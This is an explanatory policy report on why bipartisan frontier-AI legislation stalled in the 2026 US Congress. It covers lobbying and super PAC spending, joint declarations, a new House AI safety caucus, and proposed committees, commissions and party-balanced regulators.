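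Several committees have jurisdiction over any broad AI bill. The June draft dealt with layoffs, bank fraud, schools, energy laboratories and the sharing of information about cyberattacks, and a long-term renewal of the law on such sharing was already stalled for other reasons. Obernolte and Trahan removed much of this by limiting the bill to the Commerce Department's work, but two committees still share the FRONTIER Act. Bills can also stall after leaving committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. They still needed Republican leaders to schedule a vote.

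Lobbying has come from several sides. ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, while the technology industry asked for weaker audits. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. A company's draft gives hesitant legislators a milder bill to support, and AI groups' election spending gives them another reason to be careful. There have been no votes on a frontier bill, so it is difficult to say how many votes any of this changed.

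White House opposition probably explains the leaders' inaction better than lobbying does. Republican leaders in Utah and Florida had dropped AI bills that the White House disliked, and Bullock noted that neither Trahan nor Obernolte appeared to have the support of their own party's leadership. The administration has since accepted that frontier models can be dangerous, but that does not necessarily make Trump more likely to sign a bill. He can already have a model withdrawn in a day, so he would gain little from a law that requires written findings, hearings and a time limit.

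The lack of a law does not yet prove that the parties cannot agree on one, because Congress may also have had too little time. By early December, the FRONTIER Act had been before the House for only four and a half months, and members spent much of that time campaigning. The TAKE IT DOWN Act took more than twice as long to become law, though hardly anyone opposed it.

All of these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. House Democrats will then be able to pass the revised FRONTIER Act or the SAFE AI Act without Obernolte. The bills will still face the Senate filibuster and a possible veto from Trump, who has asked Congress for preemption three times.

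## Campaigns and institutions that bring left and right together on AI

Any sponsor who reintroduces an AI bill in January 2027 will need more Republican support than the 2026 versions attracted. Campaigners outside Congress are trying to build that support with joint statements, pledges and election money. Members of Congress have formed a caucus on AI safety and proposed new committees. Other options are expert commissions and regulators with seats for both parties.

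### Joint statements

The organisers of a joint statement hope to protect politicians from criticism within their own parties. A Republican who wants limits on AI can point to the signature of Steve Bannon, and a Democrat can point to that of Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

Both signed a demand for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far surpass people at nearly every intellectual task. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, released the demand on October 22, 2025. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely. The institute counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of the conservative broadcaster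 Glenn Beck and seven former members of Congress from both parties.

The politicians the institute highlighted had all left office, so signing carried less political risk for them than it would have for a sitting member. Even so, The Star's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) described Bannon's support as a sign of growing unease on the populist right. The signatories also agreed on a specific goal, which few left-right alliances on AI have done. But they did not specify who would decide that scientists agree, how to measure public buy-in, or how a government would detect a banned project.

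*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) covers much more. The coalition behind it wrote the text in several workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). Bannon, Beck and Rice signed this one too, so its main new supporters were organisations, including the technology institute of the AFL-CIO labour federation, a teachers' union, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Unlike a famous signatory, groups like these have members they can ask to call a legislator's office.

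The declaration's 33 principles include something for every camp in the coalition. Religious conservatives get a principle that AI should not supplant family, friendship and faith communities. Progressives get opposition to monopolies and a call to share AI's economic benefits, and people worried about catastrophe get an off-switch and the ban on superintelligence. Nobody had to give up much to accept the list, which does not mention preemption or competition with China, two issues that have caused much of the trouble in Congress. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, added a note that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work before becoming policy.

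The campaign also commissioned a poll of 1,004 likely voters, *AI Principles* (2026), in which 69% supported prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it. Only 45% agreed strongly, and 24% were unsure. Respondents had first chosen between statements in six pairs, which may have raised support for the ban. In the last pair, 80% preferred a statement about human control, children and accountability to one that included "markets should decide what works". A voter who likes markets but also wants child protection had no good option in that pair.

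There is little evidence that either document has changed a legislator's position. Senator Bernie Sanders now calls for a ban on superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), but he was already one of the AI industry's harshest critics. A sitting Republican who changed position and cited the declaration would be better evidence. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute also launched an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. If it had picked those states at random from a longer list, researchers could have compared opinion there with opinion in the states it left out.

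### Shared goals and shared opponents

The alliance that defeated the moratorium on state AI laws agreed on what to block but not on what to do next. One way to tell whether a coalition shares a goal or only an opponent is to ask what its members would do if that opponent gave in.

Members of the pro-human coalition share both a long list of aims and a dislike of Silicon Valley, which Hardin's announcement accuses of a "reckless race-to-replace humans". If the companies accepted off-switches and child protection, the coalition's unions would still want a say over automation, and some of its conservatives might not support the unions on that.

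People who disagree on most issues can unite behind a narrow request. In 2026 more than two dozen AI safety advocates from the left and right sent a letter asking the Trump administration to publish details of its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that the advocacy groups ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. Critics need to read the framework whether they suspect it is too weak or suspect it gives officials too much power. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release it.

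### Pledges and groups with leaders from both parties

Campaigns use candidate pledges, such as the AI Pact, to seek commitments before an election, when politicians most want support. A pledge can be stronger than a joint statement because the people who sign it may later vote on bills. The best-known American example is the promise never to raise income taxes that the activist Grover Norquist has asked candidates to sign since the 1980s. Most Republicans in Congress have signed it, and it is easy to enforce because anyone can tell whether a bill raises taxes. A promise to support "responsible AI" would be nearly useless because a candidate could keep it while voting for or against almost any bill. A promise to oppose preemption unless it comes with mandatory testing would be easier to check, but fewer candidates would sign it.

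Other campaigners have built permanent organisations. Chris Stewart, a former Republican representative from Utah, and Brad Carson, a former Democratic representative from Oklahoma who also leads ARI, founded Public First to support stronger AI rules. Carson said that the issue "transcends party labels", according to Raw Story's *'Transcends party labels'*. Both can still reach old colleagues and explain an idea in terms that their own party likes. But their involvement doesn't commit either party to anything, and both wanted more regulation from the start, so there is little disagreement at the top of the group about its goal.

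### Election money on both sides

Public First and its main rival, Leading the Future, are networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates' campaigns. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation and one national standard. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) lists its largest donors as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave $25 million. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026).

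An AI company is also Public First's best-known backer. Urwin (2026) reports in *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* that Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the network's nonprofit arm, which does not have to disclose its donors. Sledge (2026) adds in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to Public First, and that Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections. Such a restriction has limited force, because a gift that pays for policy advertising can free other donors' money for campaigns.

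Both networks have a separate arm for each party. Leading the Future spends on Democrats through Think Big and on Republicans through American Mission, while Public First uses Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. This lets them address each party's voters in that party's language. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that an American Mission advertisement in Texas called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI. Gober won the primary, but his victory is weak evidence of what Texans think of AI. The donors support both parties, but their advertisements strengthen party loyalty, so voters may never see the parties cooperate on AI.

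Most of the money went to primaries. Sledge counted $50.7 million from the two networks, including $21.3 million spent supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a Democrat who had co-written New York's RAISE Act. Public First outspent Leading the Future, which opposed Bores, by nearly two to one in that race, but Bores still lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so Leading the Future stopped Bores without gaining an ally.

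In the general election, the networks were more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The table shows the November results of some closely watched races. Its spending figures include money spent on the candidates in earlier primaries, and come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

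| Race | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Graham lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |
| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Flint conceded |
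| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | – | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Marques lost |

Each network got the result it wanted in only some of these races. The Democratic landslide explains much of the pattern, since most of the candidates the networks supported here were Republicans. In South Carolina the money may have hurt Graham, whose opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". In Utah, Doug Fiefia, the Republican whose AI bill the White House had opposed, attacked AI super PACs in his state Senate campaign and won his primary in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

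Florida's 25th District is the clearest case of AI money crossing party lines. The network that wants lighter regulation supported the Democrat and the network that wants stronger regulation supported the Republican, the reverse of what the parties' usual positions on regulating business would suggest.

### Can donors buy support from both parties?

*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by the campaign finance reform group Campaign Legal Center, counts more than $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms. It argues that such spending can decide whether a new member of Congress supports a bill that the donors oppose. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Kentucky Republican, told Amodei in a public exchange that Congress would never "bite the hand that feeds it". His complaint also applies to companies that ask for regulation,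 because they could shape the rules to suit themselves.

The cryptocurrency industry is the main precedent. According to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026), it spent $130 million on the 2024 elections, supporting friendly candidates in both parties. In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, a law on digital coins tied to the dollar that the industry wanted, by 68 to 30 in the Senate and 308 to 122 in the House. Many Democrats voted for it, perhaps because of the industry's spending, but Trump and the Republican majority also wanted the law, and some of the Democrats had favoured crypto before they received any help.

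High win rates are weak evidence of influence. An article on Rep. Ted Lieu's official website reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries. A group that picked 28 candidates who each had a 90% chance of winning would expect about 25 victories even if its money made no difference. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which lets donors reward friends and look powerful at little risk. The threat of spending may matter more than the spending itself if legislators avoid a position for fear of an expensive campaign against them. That fear probably shrank in November, when the Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat despite more than $64 million from the crypto industry.

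Political donations do seem to help people get meetings with policymakers. In a 2016 experiment, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had an advocacy group ask 191 congressional offices to meet local supporters, and randomly varied whether the request said that these people were donors. Senior policymakers were available three to four times as often for donors. Meetings don't guarantee votes, but members who hear mostly from donors may come to share the donors' view of what is practical.

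Once Congress votes on a frontier AI bill, researchers could test whether money changed votes. They could compare members who received help with members of the same party, ideology and kind of district who did not, adjusting for what each had said about AI before the money arrived. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but Leading the Future still has just over $20 million left.

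### A caucus without formal power

The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus started on November 19, 2026. According to Representative George Whitesides, it will call in developers, experts and officials to brief members after serious AI incidents, connect congressional offices with outside advisers, and give members who sit on none of the relevant committees a way to contribute. Any group of House members can form a caucus, which can study a subject and endorse bills but cannot issue subpoenas, amend a bill or send one to the floor.

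The briefings could help with accuracy, since most members have no AI specialist on their staff and many learned about the Hugging Face breach from the news. They will be more useful if members also hear from people who can contradict the developer whose system failed.

The caucus has 29 founding members, including three co-chairs. Of the 29, 21 are Democrats and eight are Republicans. Smalley found the number of Republicans notable given that the White House opposes regulating AI. The Democrats range from the progressive Greg Casar to the moderate Josh Gottheimer. Jay Obernolte and Celeste Maloy, who disagree about preemption, are both members, so the caucus could become a place to negotiate over it.

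Three of the caucus's eight Republicans come from Utah, which has only four House seats. Fiefia and Stewart are also from Utah. Republican interest in AI safety may therefore depend partly on local networks, and a campaign that succeeds there might not work in Texas or Ohio. Overriding a veto in the House could take up to 32 Republican votes, four times as many as the caucus has.

Technology donors also support caucus members. White's election-night page, *Election results*, lists super PAC support of $2.8 million for Ritchie Torres, $512,000 for Gottheimer and $150,000 for the Virginia Republican Ben Cline. These figures combine crypto and AI money, so they don't show how much came from AI groups or what those groups wanted.

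### Select and joint committees

House Democrats have discussed a stronger body, a select committee on AI with subpoena power. LaCasse reports that Bill Foster of Illinois and Ted Lieu of California are leading the effort and that the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, is open to it. The main obstacle may be fellow Democrats on the committees that already oversee AI, who would have to share jurisdiction.

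The new majority could create the committee without a single Republican vote. Whether Republicans took part seriously would depend on its rules and on whom their leaders appointed. Three recent select committees turned out very differently:

- The committee on competition with China, created in 2023, could not report bills. But its Republican chair, Mike Gallagher, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote the bill to make TikTok's Chinese owner sell the app. The House passed it by 352 to 65 eight days after they introduced it, and a version soon became law. Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcing it.
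- The committee on the attack of January 6, 2021 had only two Republicans, both critics of Trump. The Democratic speaker had rejected two of the Republican leader's choices, and he withdrew the rest.
- The committee on modernising Congress, which worked from 2019 to 2022, had six members from each party and needed a two-thirds vote to make a recommendation. It dealt mostly with matters such as staffing and technology, on which agreement is easier.

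An AI committee could have equal numbers of members from each party to write its reports, like the modernisation committee, and let either side's senior member call witnesses. Requiring a two-thirds vote for subpoenas would be riskier, because a few members could then protect a company from investigation.

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, prefers a joint committee of both chambers on AI safety, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Officials and companies would not have to explain the same incident to several committees, and members could build knowledge over many years. The atomic committee's power came largely from handling every bill on its subject, whereas today's joint committees cannot send bills to the floor. Slotkin's committee would be weak without that ability, but if it alone saw secret information and handled legislation, companies would need to win over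 only one committee. Congress could avoid this by giving the joint committee full access to incident reports while letting other committees read them and write rival bills.

### When commissions change the law

Congress can hand a problem to an expert commission for a fixed time. Party leaders usually choose equal numbers of members, often former officials who will not run for office again, and the commission publishes recommendations that Congress can ignore. The 9/11 Commission had five Republicans and five Democrats, led by the Republican Thomas Kean and the Democrat Lee Hamilton. It issued a unanimous report in July 2004, and Congress reorganised the intelligence agencies that December, after victims' families lobbied hard for the changes. But members were less willing to give up their own powers, and Congress did not adopt the commission's proposal to reorganise congressional oversight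 of intelligence. One option in that proposal was a joint committee modelled on the former Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

In *Crises, Commissions, and Reform* (2014), the political scientist Jordan Tama found that national security commissions formed after a crisis tended to lead to more reform than those formed in ordinary times. A crisis makes politicians want to act, and a unanimous report gives them a proposal that neither party wrote. But crises also lead to laws without commissions, so the comparison cannot show how much the reports contributed.

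Congress created one such body for AI in 2018, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was its chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice-chair. Congress adopted a number of its recommendations in defence bills, a better record of enactment than the later House task force has. But the commission's 15 members included executives from large technology companies with an interest in government spending on AI. The privacy group EPIC had to sue to get a federal court ruling that open-records and open-meetings laws applied to it.

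In 2023 Lieu and the Colorado Republican Ken Buck proposed a 20-member commission on AI regulation, with each party choosing half the members. Congress did not pass their bill. Such a commission could also be too slow. The national security commission published its final report about two and a half years after Congress created it. A commission that started in April 2027 and took as long would report in the autumn of 2029, when its evidence from 2027 would be badly out of date. A panel with six months to investigate one incident would suit AI better, especially if the law required Congress to vote on its recommendations.

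### Regulators with seats for both parties

Many federal commissions, including the FTC, have a party-balance rule like the FCC's, which lets one party hold no more than three of the five seats. Critics long suspected that presidents could get around these rules by giving the other party's seats to people who secretly agreed with them.

In *Partisan Balance with Bite* (2018), Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel used data on hundreds of appointees to 23 agencies and found that party-balance rules now produce real ideological differences. As conservatives left the Democratic Party and liberals left the Republican Party, presidents had fewer sympathisers to choose from in the other party. This is good evidence that party balance brings in people with different general outlooks, but weaker evidence that it brings in people with different views on AI. A commission could have a pro-industry Republican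 and a pro-industry Democrat who disagree about taxes and abortion but want the same lenient rules for developers.

Balanced membership also does not give the minority power, because three commissioners can outvote two on everything, as they did on net neutrality. But at the Federal Election Commission, which enforces the law on super PACs, either party can block enforcement, because no more than three of the six members may come from one party and most important decisions need four votes. A similar deadlock over AI could leave a dangerous model in use.

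The president's power to dismiss commissioners is a more basic weakness. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress could bar the president from removing FTC commissioners without a reason such as neglect of duty. Trump claimed no such reason when he dismissed the FTC's two Democrats in March 2025, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. That September the Supreme Court let Trump keep her out of office while it considered whether to overturn the 1935 decision. It had already issued similar orders about Democrats on boards for labour relations and product safety. The legal protection therefore did not keep these commissioners in office during their lawsuits, and a regulator can make many decisions in that time.

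A party-balance rule limits how many members of a commission may come from one party, but it does not require the president to appoint anyone from the other, so minority seats can stay empty. Congress could require at least one vote from each party for certain decisions, such as weakening a safety standard. The majority could not make those decisions while the minority seats were empty, which would give the president a reason to fill them. Emergency orders against a dangerous model would need an exception. The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act instead give the main powers to the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time.

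### Comparing the methods

The ratings in this table are judgements. The last column covers evidence that a method changes policy, which is easier to find than evidence that it improves policy.

| Method | Who is included | Power to decide | Access to expertise | Exposure to capture | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statements | Widest range, including unions, churches and populists | None | Good on AI, little on drafting laws | Low to moderate: the organiser chooses the text | Weak: no clear case of a changed vote |
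| Candidate pledges | Candidates who agree to sign | Indirect, through later votes | Low | Moderate: the sponsor writes the promise | Weak for AI; the tax pledge is a partial precedent |
| Two-party advocacy groups and super PACs | Leaders and candidates of both parties who share the group's aim | None, but influence over elections | Moderate to good | High: a few donors supply much of the money | Moderate on access to politicians, weak on AI votes |
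| House AI caucus | 21 Democrats and eight Republicans at launch | None | Potentially good, through briefings | Moderate: companies help to supply the information | Too new to judge |
| House select committee | Members whom party leaders choose | Subpoenas, but usually no power to report bills | Good if it hires specialist staff | Moderate: other committees can compete | Mixed: the precedents differ widely |
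| Joint committee | Members of both parties and both chambers | High if it can report bills, otherwise low | Very good, with long service and secret information | High if it has a monopoly | Moderate: one powerful precedent, with serious faults |
| Expert commission | Usually former officials, executives and academics | None: Congress must act | Very good | Moderate to high: members may have financial interests | Moderate: works best after a crisis |
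| Party-balanced regulator | Commissioners from both parties, if the president appoints and keeps them | High: can issue binding rules | Very good, with permanent staff | Moderate to high: industry and the president can both press it | Good on ideological balance, weak on better rules |
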